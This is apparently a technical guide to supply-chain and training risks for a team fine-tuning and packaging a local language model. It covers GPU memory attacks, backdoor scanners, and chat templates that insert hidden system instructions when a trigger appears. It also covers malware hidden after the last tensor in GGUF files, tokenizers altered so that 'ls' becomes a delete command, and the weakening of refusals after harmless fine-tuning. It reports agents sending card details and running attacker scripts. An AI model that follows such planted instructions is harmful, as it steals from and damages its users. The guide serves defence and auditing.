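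To do this, the attacker had to run programs on the same card as the victim and get the victim's weights into memory next to their own. That can happen when cloud customers take turns on one card. Nobody else uses the card in the pair's workstation, and a hostile package there could overwrite the weights directly, which is far easier than hammering memory. The researchers found no flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080. The pair's RTX 5090 corrects single flipped bits within its memory chips, which makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

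The A6000 has optional error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra check bits and can repair one wrong bit in each small group. Turning it on stopped the GPUHammer attack, but it uses about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. That seems worthwhile for a card shared with strangers.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC protects less well than it had seemed to. Its attack used a more intense pattern of memory accesses and produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same group. ECC can detect two wrong bits but can't repair them, and it may not recognise three. With ECC on, the attack caused an unrepairable error about once an hour, which stopped the card until somebody reset it.

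The attack also let an ordinary program take full control of the computer by corrupting the tables the card uses to manage its memory. If a container can use an affected card, it might not stop a hostile package that carries this attack. Lin and colleagues tested the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, all from an older generation than the pair's card. With ECC on, they showed the takeover only on the A6000. ECC is still worth having because it repairs single bit flips, including accidental ones.

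### Looking for a hidden backdoor

Ordinary testing rarely finds a trigger because there are too many possible phrases to try. Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It gets the model to reproduce memorised text, then looks for recurring strings. It then tries each string as an input and ranks the strings by how they change the model's predictions and attention (how much weight the model gives to earlier tokens when processing each token).

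*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports a scanner that detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose trigger always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The pair's model is well within the tested range of 270 million to 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 correctly about 5% of the time. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code in varying forms, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of the six models.

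The method works best for a fixed phrase stored in the weights. It may miss a trigger that varies or depends on context, such as a topic or a date, especially if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. It also isn't designed for a model that becomes harmful only after quantization, so the pair would have to scan the tuned and quantized versions too.

Other detectors examine the weights without running the model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) measures how an adapter's change to each of four attention matrices per layer is spread across different directions. The detector learns what is normal from 400 harmless adapters for the same base model. On three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, it cleanly separated harmless adapters from poisoned ones, though the attackers made no effort to avoid detection. A hub could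 use it to screen large numbers of uploads, but a team with an unusual base model would first need a few hundred trustworthy adapters.

CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored models before a company deploys them. Any such detector has to catch backdoors made by attackers who know how it works, and another result from the same month suggests how much that knowledge can matter.

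*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads part of the trigger directly from a tuned model's weights, without learning from examples of poisoned models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, it ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first in the whole vocabulary. The researchers fixed the method's rule before building those backdoors, so they couldn't have adjusted it to fit. They then tested an attacker who designed the training around the parts of the model that the method examines. The method recovered the trigger in none of those 16 cases, and in the eight with a reported success rate, the trigger still worked every time. Traces remained in some of the weights, so a better version of the method might find them. The two models in the main test were small, with about 360 million weights each.

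A backdoor may be easier to notice when it becomes active. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple probes that read a model's internal signals. In models with deliberate backdoors, these probes distinguished imminent bad behaviour from normal operation almost perfectly. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch backdoors off by pushing those signals in the opposite direction. In 16 models with up to 8 billion weights, directions based on the probe's questions worked no better than random ones. Directions based on the actual trigger worked better, but this method requires knowing the trigger, and anyone who knew it would already know not to use the model.

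## Can a template, tokenizer or settings file change what the model does?

All three can change what a model does without changing its weights. A chat template can add instructions that the user never sees. A tokenizer can turn the model's output into different words, and a settings file can stop the model from using certain words. In November 2026 a researcher found five models on Hugging Face with chat templates written to attack the people who ran them.

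### How a template builds the text

A language model reads one long sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for who said what. The chat template builds that sequence from the list of messages, adding markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. Most templates are small programs in Jinja2, a language with loops, conditions and ways to cut and join text. The software runs the template before every reply.

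Suppose a customer asks, "Where is my order?" Llama 3's template puts the word "user" between markers that open and close a header, then adds the question and a second header with the word "assistant". The model continues from there. Mistral's template puts the question between opening and closing instruction tags, without naming the speaker, and the model answers after the closing tag. The customer sees the same question in both cases. Each model has learned its own format, so using the wrong template by accident can also spoil the answers.

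A flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models from Python, let a template run code on the user's computer until 2024, when the developers restricted what templates can call. That restriction can't stop a template from adding an instruction for the model, because templates are meant to add text.

### An instruction the user never sees

In July 2025, the company Pillar Security demonstrated an attack that works through a model's template. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) describes a copy of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini with an altered template and unchanged weights. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but when a user asked for a web page, the template added an instruction to include a malicious script.

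A user could have checked the template on Hugging Face's website and still missed a harmful one. A GGUF repository often has several files with different levels of quantization, each with its own template, and the site displayed only the first file's template. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and a harmful one in the 4-bit file that most people want. Hugging Face told Pillar that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability. LM Studio, a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for what they download.

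Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, then tested the method on 18 models. Let T(m) be the text that the original template produces from a conversation m. The altered template T′ looks for a trigger phrase τ in the user's latest message and adds a hidden instruction π if it finds one:

T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the latest user message contains τ

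T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The change takes fewer than ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds. It adds the hidden instruction as a system message, which developers use to set a model's task and which models are trained to prioritize. A chat window normally shows only the user's message and the reply, so the added text doesn't appear there. If the pair's model had such a template, the word "invoice" in a customer's email could make the model recommend a different payment page.

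### Tests on 18 models

The models came from seven families and had between 1 and 72 billion weights. Granite was not among them, but the method needs only a template and a model that follows instructions. In the main test, the researchers asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with the clean or the altered template, and with or without the trigger, "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers.

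With the altered template, average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the trigger was present. The wrong answers were fluent and often close to the truth, such as 1881 instead of 1884 for the year Nikola Tesla moved to the United States. The researchers repeated the test on three of the models with four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of the pair's model.

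| Engine | Clean template, no trigger | Clean template, trigger | Altered template, no trigger | Altered template, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | 96.0% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 7.2% |
| Ollama | 94.2% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 7.6% |
| vLLM | 95.6% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 4.4% |
| SGLang | 94.6% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 2.4% |

Without the trigger, both templates produce identical text, so the small differences between the first and third columns must come from something else in the test runs. Ordinary testing will miss a backdoor in the template, as it would one in the weights, unless a tester happens to use the trigger.

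In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address. The models included it in about 90% of replies when the address was in plain view, 81% when it was in an invisible comment and 67% when it was encoded. No model included it without the trigger. Larger models tended to follow the hidden instructions more reliably. In the factual test, for example, accuracy fell to 19.2% for the smallest Llama model and to 0.2% for the largest. Qwen3-4B was the least affected and still answered 67.6% of the questions correctly.

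The consequences are more serious for agents, which are models that can use tools. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, Mistral-8B carried out the attacker's goal in 60.9% of triggered runs, GPT-OSS-20B in 68.9% and Qwen3-8B in 19.2%. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Qwen3 rarely refused, so its lower rate isn't evidence that it recognised the attack. Instead, it often concentrated on the user's task or ran out of room for its reasoning before it acted.

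A trigger can also be text that appears in normal use. In a demonstration with a web-browsing agent, the words "Card Number" and "CVV", which appear on checkout pages, triggered the template. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent invented card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual.

### Which defences worked

Defences against hidden instructions usually look for them in users' messages, web pages and documents. They gave little protection here because the template adds its instruction as a system message. Fogel and colleagues tried three defences from Agent Security Bench, another set of agent tasks. Without a defence, Mistral-8B followed the hidden instruction in 83.0% of runs. Two of the defences reduced this only to 82.0% and 78.7%. The third reduced it to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

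Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered models that the researchers uploaded. A scanner could look for templates that check a user's message for a specific phrase and then add a system message. According to Fogel and colleagues, this rule would have detected both of the poisoned files they considered, though an attacker who expected it could disguise the logic.

Comparing the template with the original publisher's version is more reliable, since any added lines show up as a difference. Fogel and colleagues doubt that this would work on a large scale because organisations often customise their templates for good reasons, and the comparison would flag every change. That is a problem for a hub, but the pair have only one template to compare, and Granite's is short enough to read in full.

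### Unread space in GGUF files

The GGUF format leaves room for a different kind of hidden content. According to the specification, which Debian distributes with its copy of the ggml software, a GGUF file has these parts, in this order:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | The letters GGUF, the format version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries |
| Metadata | Named values, including the architecture, the tokenizer's vocabulary and the chat template |
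| Tensor table | Each tensor's name, shape, number type and starting position |
| Padding | Zeros up to the next multiple of the alignment, usually 32 bytes |
| Tensor data | The weights |

To load a tensor, a program gets its starting position from the table, calculates its length from the shape and number type, and reads that many bytes. The header doesn't give the file's total length, so nothing requires the program to read past the last tensor.

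Suppose the tensor data begins at byte 10,000,000 of a file. The last tensor starts 4,380,000,000 bytes after that and is 20,000,000 bytes long, so the model ends at byte 4,410,000,000. If the file is 4,421,470,000 bytes long, no inference engine reads its last 11.47 MB, and the model loads and answers normally whatever those bytes contain. A few bytes of padding there would be harmless, but 11 MB needs an explanation.

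Safetensors files can't carry such an addition because the loader (source code on docs.rs) rejects any file that continues past the last tensor. This check doesn't cover the chat template, which a safetensors repository stores in a separate file that is just as easy to alter.

### Five harmful models in November 2026

On 26 November 2026 the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five harmful models from two accounts. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) gives the number of downloads for each account's models.

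| Account | Models | Downloads by 27 November | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF | 1,488 | Windows malware after the last tensor, and an altered template |
| Mir2k | Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF | 458 | The same, with the malware compressed |
| timdedid | Three identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights | 482 | A template with hidden instructions for agents |

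Mir2k uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates. The malware was already in the files, but nothing would start it. On 26 November the account replaced both templates. The new ones added a system message that made the model begin every reply with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. Loading the model did not start the malware, but if a user pasted that line into a PowerShell window, it extracted the malware from the model file and started it.

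Anyone who inspected the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, which is one reason to pin a revision. A copy pinned to that day's revision would still have contained the malware, but not the template that led users to run it.

The malware, called ollie, could steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes and the screen, and use an idle computer to mine cryptocurrency. It also targeted two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

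The timdedid template inserted a false system instruction whenever the user's latest message contained "What is". The instruction told the agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The phrase is so common that almost anyone who used the model would have triggered the insertion, but the attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is not publicly known.

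The "2400+ Victims" in the report's title refers to 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Both attacks needed a further step, and the number of infected computers is unknown. Düzgün also publishes gguf-radar, a free tool that looks for these templates and hidden bytes and rebuilds a clean file with the same weights, and so has some interest in drawing attention to the danger.

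*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the findings some independent support. Cornelißen confirmed on 29 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, and found a copy of a timdedid model still available in Ollama's own model library, with a hash that matched the one in Düzgün's report. This shows that the file was in circulation, but Cornelißen did not analyse it or test gguf-radar. Because the tool had been public for only two days, Cornelißen advises reading its code before running it, and running it in isolation.

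An earlier survey, Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, had found no such attacks. Hodgkinson examined the templates of about 156,000 GGUF models listed in January 2026 and narrowed them down to about 50 worth reading. Some embedded templates differed from the ones their repositories displayed, but mostly in style or because the publisher intended them for a different program. The survey covered only about the first 20 MB of each file, which is enough to find a template but would have missed any malware after the last tensor.

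According to Cornelißen, Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and the pair's model is more than twice that size at 4 bits.

### Altered tokenizers and settings

A tokenizer splits text into tokens for the model to read and turns the token numbers the model produces back into text. The file tokenizer.json contains the list that links each number to a piece of text. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), a report from the security company HiddenLayer, shows the effect of changing one entry in that list.

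In one demonstration with Microsoft's Phi-4, Divyanshu changed the text for the token "ls", a command that lists files, to a command that deletes a file of passwords and keys. When the user asked for a list of files, the model chose the correct token, but the computer received the delete command. A second change routed every web address the model wrote through the attacker's server. A third altered the bracket that ends each tool call, which added another call that sent out the machine's stored credentials.

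Divyanshu gives no success rates, but the substitution doesn't depend on influencing the model, because it happens after the model has generated its tokens. It has no trigger, so it changes the text every time the model uses the affected token. The pair could notice a change to web addresses by asking for a reply with a link and reading the raw output. They would be much less likely to notice a change to a rare token.

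The same attack works on GGUF files, which store the token list in their metadata. Fine-tuning doesn't rebuild the vocabulary, so if the pair started from a base model with an altered tokenizer, they would probably copy the alteration into their own repository.

Changes in the other direction, from text to tokens, affect what the model reads. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* describes a tokenizer that makes a model read "deny" as "allow". The attacker needs write access to the tokenizer file or to the folder where the software caches it, which a hostile package on the pair's workstation would have. Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift* describes a less severe change to the rules for joining characters into tokens. The same sentences then used more tokens, which makes a model slower and more expensive to run.

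Settings files leave less room for false instructions, but they still affect the output. generation_config.json sets how random the replies are and which token ends them, and it can list tokens that the model must not produce. Editing an adapter's settings file can attach the adapter to a different base model or make its effect much stronger, without changing any weights.

### Comparing the files before packaging

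Before the pair package their model, they should compare its accompanying files with those in IBM's repository, at the commit they recorded at download. A volunteer's GGUF copy is a poor reference because it may contain the change they are looking for. Files with matching hashes need no further comparison, but the pair should be able to explain every difference in the rest.

| File | What to compare | A difference with a harmless explanation |
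|---|---|---|
| chat_template.jinja | Every line | A change the pair made themselves |
| tokenizer.json, vocab.json, merges.txt | The text for each token number, and the joining rules | New tokens the pair added for training |
| tokenizer_config.json, special_tokens_map.json | The marker tokens, and any template stored inside | A padding token that the training program set |
| config.json | The architecture, the sizes and any link to Python files | The version of the library that saved the file |
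| generation_config.json | Ending tokens, randomness and forbidden tokens | A default the pair chose |
| Every GGUF file | The template, the token list and the end of the last tensor | The quantization type and the model's name |

Training libraries sometimes save a JSON file with different spacing or key order, which changes its hash but not its meaning. A short script that loads the original and saved files and compares their values avoids these false alarms. For the vocabulary, the script should check that every original token number still maps to the same text.

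When reading changes to a template, the pair should look for web addresses, commands or sentences addressed to the model, and conditions that depend on a message's wording. Some templates contain these for good reasons. Fogel and colleagues wrote one that removes false role markers from users' messages and labels the messages as untrusted. Together with a safety instruction, it raised the refusal rate for jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) by about 12 percentage points on average across seven models. If the pair can't explain a line, they should go back to IBM's version of the file.

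To check a GGUF file, the pair can convert IBM's untouched model with the same program and compare the two files' metadata. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and shows the lines that differ. Pillar has also released a free scanner for suspicious templates, and *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) recommends it for inspecting downloaded files.

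People who run somebody else's GGUF file can override the template inside it. The llama.cpp option `--chat-template-file` loads a template from a separate file, so a user can read the original publisher's version and supply that. The vocabulary still comes from the GGUF file, so it needs to be compared with the original publisher's separately.

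## How can a tuned model break without any attacker?

A tuned model can break at any step between formatting the training text and copying the finished files, often without an error message. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon found 61 faults when it tested five newly released models in three training frameworks. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that the run continued and the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) kept falling, but the model was wrong. At least 16 of the silent faults were in runs that also passed a check for stable training. Amazon's runs mostly used several machines with eight graphics cards each, so some of these faults couldn't occur on the pair's workstation, but mistakes in formatting, saving and exporting could.

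### Text that differs between training and use

The wrong chat template can spoil a model's answers, and even two models tuned from the same base may need different templates. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of two models built on Mistral 7B. Smaller differences between training and use, such as a missing newline or a trailing space, can also noticeably degrade a model, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). Another common mistake is adding the beginning-of-text marker twice, once in the template and once in the tokenizer.

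Text that looks identical can produce different tokens. *Tokenization Gotchas* shows that Axolotl, a training tool, tokenizes each part of a prompt separately and then joins the tokens, while Hugging Face's template joins the text before it is tokenized. As a result, the opening bracket of the same instruction tag becomes token 518 with one method and token 29961 with the other.

A template can also delete training text. *Edge-Deployable LLM Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU for Telecom Network Troubleshooting* (2026) reports that one model's template removed the written reasoning from every example, so the model would never have learned from that reasoning.

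To test for all of this, the pair can pass twenty emails with their replies through both the training program and the program that will run the finished model, then compare the token IDs. Any difference needs an explanation. They should also turn the tokens that count towards the loss back into text. If they train only on replies, that text should contain the whole reply and its end token, and nothing from the customer's email.

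### Replies that don't stop

A reply ends when the model produces a token that the software recognises as an end token. The model has to learn to produce that token, and the settings have to list it.

Padding can prevent a model from learning the end token. To process examples of different lengths together, the software fills the shorter ones with a padding token, which Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* leaves out of the loss. Many guides have told users to use the end token for padding. Some data loaders then also leave the real end token of each reply out of the loss, so the model never learns to stop. Wen and colleagues found a similar fault in the training of GLM-5.3-Flash, where the software left out the end token.

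Microsoft's Phi-4 shows how the settings can go wrong. Unsloth found that its tokenizer named the wrong end token. Later, the generation settings listed only one of the two tokens that Phi-4 uses to end its replies. According to a proposed correction in Microsoft's repository, after the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." the unlisted token had a probability of 72% and the listed one 27%. Software that always picks the most likely token therefore missed the end of the reply and kept generating unrelated text up to the length limit. Listing both tokens fixed the problem.

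The pair can generate fifty replies with a generous length limit and count how many reach that limit. If any do, they should check the last token of a training example and the `eos_token_id` value in generation_config.json. Forgather's *eos and generate stopping* explains that if the settings specify no end token, only the length limit stops the model.

### Training errors behind a normal loss curve

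The training loss measures how well the model fits its examples, so it can fall even when the examples or the model are wrong. When one framework loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of one matrix in each of the 32 experts, the parallel sub-networks in every layer. The matrices were square, so the swap did not change their shapes. Wen and colleagues report that training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss still fell and the run passed the stability check.

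The pair can catch a bad load by measuring the untouched model's loss on some emails in a second program and comparing it with the loss at the first training step. The loss curve alone might not reveal the problem in time. *TTrace* (2025) shows a faulty run whose loss stayed close to the correct loss for about 4,000 steps, and the pair's whole run may last only a few hundred.

A well-known error of this type affected Hugging Face's training loop, and many others, until October 2024. A card with little free memory can process only a few examples at a time, so the software adds up the gradients from several small batches before it changes the weights. This is called gradient accumulation, and it should give the same result as one large batch. Let Lᵢ be the total loss of small batch i, mᵢ the number of tokens that count in it, and G the number of small batches. The correct loss is

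(L₁ + … + L_G) / (m₁ + … + m_G)

but the software computed

(L₁/m₁ + … + L_G/m_G) / G

Suppose one small batch has 10 tokens with a total loss of 20, and another has 90 tokens with a total loss of 90. The correct average loss per token is 110/100, or 1.1. The faulty formula averages the two batch averages, 2.0 and 1.0, to get 1.5. Each token in the short batch then counts nine times as much as one in the long batch, so the pair's model would have learned too much from short emails.

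Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) traces the discovery to 2021, but the fault remained until Benjamin Marie noticed it again three years later. Unsloth split a total batch of 16 examples in different ways, and the reported loss rose with the number of splits. The weights of the finished adapters differed from those of the adapter trained without splitting by 0.020 to 0.029 (the length of the difference vector). Rounding alone accounted for about 0.007. Neither Unsloth nor Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) measured how much worse the models' answers became, so the practical damage is unclear. The same test can still be used to check any training program, since one large batch and several small ones should give nearly the same loss when the examples and starting weights are the same.

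Rounding can also erase the training. Granite's weights use the BF16 (bfloat16) format, which has about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values, such as 0.0200195 and 0.0201416, are about 0.00012 apart. If a training step adds 0.00005 to a weight of 0.0200195, the result is 0.0200695, which rounds back to 0.0200195. Even a thousand such steps, with rounding after each one, would leave the weight unchanged.

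A typical step of the Adam optimizer changes a weight by roughly the learning rate. In one run with a learning rate of 0.000005 and weights stored only in BF16, Wen and colleagues found that 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step kept their old values, although the loss looked normal. Keeping the trained weights in 32 bits prevents this. That takes much more memory for a full model, but the pair's adapter would need only 34 MB. The pair can check for the problem by saving the adapter before and after one step and counting how many weights changed.

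### Interrupted saves and full disks

A 16-bit checkpoint of an 8.8-billion-weight model takes about 53 GB with its optimizer state, so ten of them fill more than half a terabyte. The pair's adapter checkpoints are only about 100 MB each, but merging writes another 17.6 GB and converting to GGUF may need a temporary copy of the same size, so the disk could well fill up at the end.

If a full disk or a power cut leaves a safetensors file unfinished, the loader detects that its length is wrong. A mixture of complete files from different models is harder to detect. Suppose the pair merge a better adapter and save the result over last week's model, but the program stops after writing two of the four weight files. All four files are valid and have the expected names and shapes, but half the layers come from each model. The pair can avoid this by saving to a new, empty folder and giving it its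 final name only after the save finishes and the model loads. The workstation needs enough free space for a second complete copy. Memory errors can also corrupt a save, though error-correcting memory repairs most of them.

Resuming from a complete checkpoint can also go wrong. In five of Amazon's faults, the software silently failed to restore part of the training state, such as the learning-rate schedule or the position in the data. In one case the optimizer lost its step count, and after the restart the loss differed by as much as 3.7% from its value in an uninterrupted run. Uninterrupted runs never differed from each other by more than 0.02%. Before relying on a checkpoint, the pair can compare a resumed run with an uninterrupted one over twenty steps.

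### Why repeating a run rarely verifies it

Two runs with the same data, settings and random seed can produce different weights. The seed fixes random choices, such as the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples, but not the order in which thousands of parallel processors add up their results. That order matters because the sums are rounded. In BF16, the next value above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice leaves 1 both times, but adding the two small numbers together first gives about 0.006, which is enough to raise 1 to 1.0078. Graphics cards usually add in a more precise format, so the differences start much smaller, but each training step builds on the last, so they can grow. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that results can differ even on the same hardware if it schedules the work differently.

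If the pair repeat their run and get a different hash, they therefore can't tell whether someone altered the first checkpoint. They can't rule out tampering from a similar loss either. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, trained an adapter for a small Qwen model with two independently written programs, and their losses on unseen text differed by 0.134% on average. That is a good sign that both programs trained correctly, but a backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger could have just as little effect on the loss.

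A training run can be repeated exactly under strict conditions. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using deterministic settings and restoring the complete state, including the optimizer, the random-number generator and the position in the data. A client who hires someone to tune a model can use this method to check short stretches of the run between saved checkpoints. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model that anyone can retrain step by step with identical results on various processors, but its main calculations ran several times slower than normal.

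### What merging can erase

Merging an adapter involves the same rounding. If the adapter adds 0.00005 to a BF16 weight of 0.0200195, the merged weight rounds back to 0.0200195. The adapter worked during training because the software kept its correction separate. Because of the rounding, subtracting the adapter from a BF16 merge won't recover IBM's weights exactly.

Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured this on NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5, which has 120 billion weights. Their adapter was deliberately small, and half of its changes were under 1.5% of the gap between neighbouring BF16 values. Merging changed only 2.6% of the adapted weights. The resulting change was 34% as large as the adapter's and had a cosine similarity of 0.26 with it (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), so only about 9% of the intended change remained in its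 original direction. The merged file loaded and ran without errors.

They then compared an ordinary adapter with one whose training included the rounding. Both merges kept about the same share of the adapter. These are the scores on two tests of programming agents:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, NVIDIA's figures | 60.7 | 71.1 |
| Base model, researchers' own runs | 63.3 | Not given |
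| Ordinary adapter, merged | 63.5 | 70.5 |
| Adapter trained with rounding, merged | 69.1 | 72.3 |

After merging, the ordinary adapter was no better than the base model when measured in the same way. The comparison doesn't include that adapter's scores before merging, so it can't show exactly how much the merge destroyed. Larger updates survive better, with the surviving share rising from 7% after five training steps to 38% at the end of the run. The pair's adapter may lose much less. They can measure the loss by subtracting IBM's weights from the merged weights and comparing the result with the scaled product of the adapter's two matrices.

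Merging in 32 bits keeps nearly all of the change. *Sol-H3* (2026) compared the two methods on a video model and found a 35% prediction error after a BF16 merge, compared with 6% when the merged weights stayed in 32 bits. For the pair, the 32-bit file would take about 35 GB. The merge can run in ordinary memory, so the file doesn't need to fit on the graphics card, and they could make the 4-bit version directly from it.

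The loss can be much worse when the base model is already in 4 bits. In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) merged an adapter into a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B and rounded the result to 4 bits again. Accuracy at sorting bank customers' questions fell from 93.0% to 55.6%, and scores on other tests fell by up to 39 percentage points. The base weights were already exactly 4-bit values, so the closest 4-bit value to a slightly changed weight was usually the old one. Rounding to minimize error therefore tends to restore the original model. When training included the rounding, merging lowered scores by at most 0.2 points.

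A different mismatch occurs when people train an adapter on a quantized base to save memory, then merge it into the full-precision model. Suppose an original weight is 0.27, the quantized base stores it as 0.30, and the adapter learns to subtract 0.02. The effective weight was 0.28 in training, but it is 0.25 after the merge. The adapter may have learned partly to correct quantization errors that the full-precision model doesn't have. The pair avoid this by training on the 16-bit base. If they used the 6 GB option instead, they could publish the adapter for use with the same quantized base, or expand that base to 16 bits and merge the adapter into it. Either way, they should test the combination they publish.

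Keeping the adapter separate avoids the merge but makes the model slower. *EpiLoRA* (2026) measured 16% more delay for an 8-billion-weight Qwen model at 16 bits, serving one request at a time. Inference software can also apply an adapter incorrectly. Sandha and colleagues describe one case where the software, without reporting an error, skipped 80 of the 232 parts of the model that the adapter should have changed.

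### Losses from quantization

Quantizing a finished model also changes its answers, and an average score can hide a large drop in one area. NVIDIA released Nemotron-3.5 in both BF16 and a mixed format with many 4-bit weights. The base model's scores in the two formats were within two points on nine of the eleven benchmarks reported by Sandha and colleagues. The low-precision version scored 2.1 points higher on Terminal-Bench but 6.5 points lower on DeepSWE, a programming test (18.2 versus 24.7). The DeepSWE figures may be noisy. NVIDIA also trained the low-precision version to imitate the original, and a simple conversion to GGUF doesn't include this training. The pair's own emails are a better test than these benchmarks.

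### Missing and mismatched files

A missing weight file usually stops the model from loading, because the index lists it. Other omissions are easier to overlook. Wen and colleagues found two frameworks whose exports left out a table of weights that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next needs, and one framework that wrote no generation settings for three models. Some loading software fills missing tensors with random numbers and prints only a warning, so reading the loading messages is important. A tokenizer from the wrong checkpoint can also load normally if its vocabulary is the right size.

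Before loading a model, Amazon's engineers fill every weight with NaN, a value meaning "not a number", so any weight the loader skips is still NaN afterwards and easy to spot. To test exports, they train for one step with the learning rate at zero, which should change nothing, and check that the exported weights match the originals bit for bit.

The pair can run a similar check without training. A new adapter has zeros in one of its two matrices, so merging it should leave IBM's weights unchanged. If it doesn't, the fault is in their merge or export script.

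### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals even when every step works correctly. This happened in the clean model that Gloaguen and colleagues used for comparison. Qi and colleagues reported the effect in 2023, and a 2024 study by He and colleagues found that the choice of harmless examples matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) credits both studies. Filtering the training data for harmful content doesn't help because there is none to remove.

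Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They gave each version 288 harmful requests and had another language model judge the answers. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Most of the runs trained rank-16 adapters on 1,600 examples, much like the pair's plan. The results for seven of the models, each trained three times on every dataset, depended heavily on the data:

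| Training data | Adapters that weakened refusals, out of 21 | Median rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, general instructions | 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly, general instructions | 18 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca, programming instructions | 15 | 15 points |
| GSM8K, mathematics problems | 3 | A few points at most |
| MedQA, medical exam questions | 0 | A few points at most |

Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before tuning and with 34% to 59% after training on the three instruction datasets. Training all its weights raised this to between 54% and 84%. Three versions of a model trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds usually differed by about 5 points, but in one case by 26. The researchers limited answers to 128 tokens, so they measured whether the model began to help, which isn't always the same as giving useful help.

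Studies disagree on whether training on mathematics makes a model less safe. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B still refused almost everything after training on GSM8K. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety for the same model and dataset. Cao and colleagues trained for only 200 steps, so longer training or a different safety test might explain the disagreement. Assuming that narrow task data is safe would be unwise. *RefusalGuard* presents a training method designed to preserve the internal patterns behind refusals. With this method, the model kept much more of its safety while still learning the mathematics.

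Cao and colleagues found that the tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally. A simple classifier trained on the original model's internal signals could separate the two at the end of the request, even in models that complied with most harmful requests. The signal weakened at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. This fits the explanation, mentioned in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If so, training on thousands of replies that begin helpfully could weaken refusals without removing the model's ability to recognise harm.

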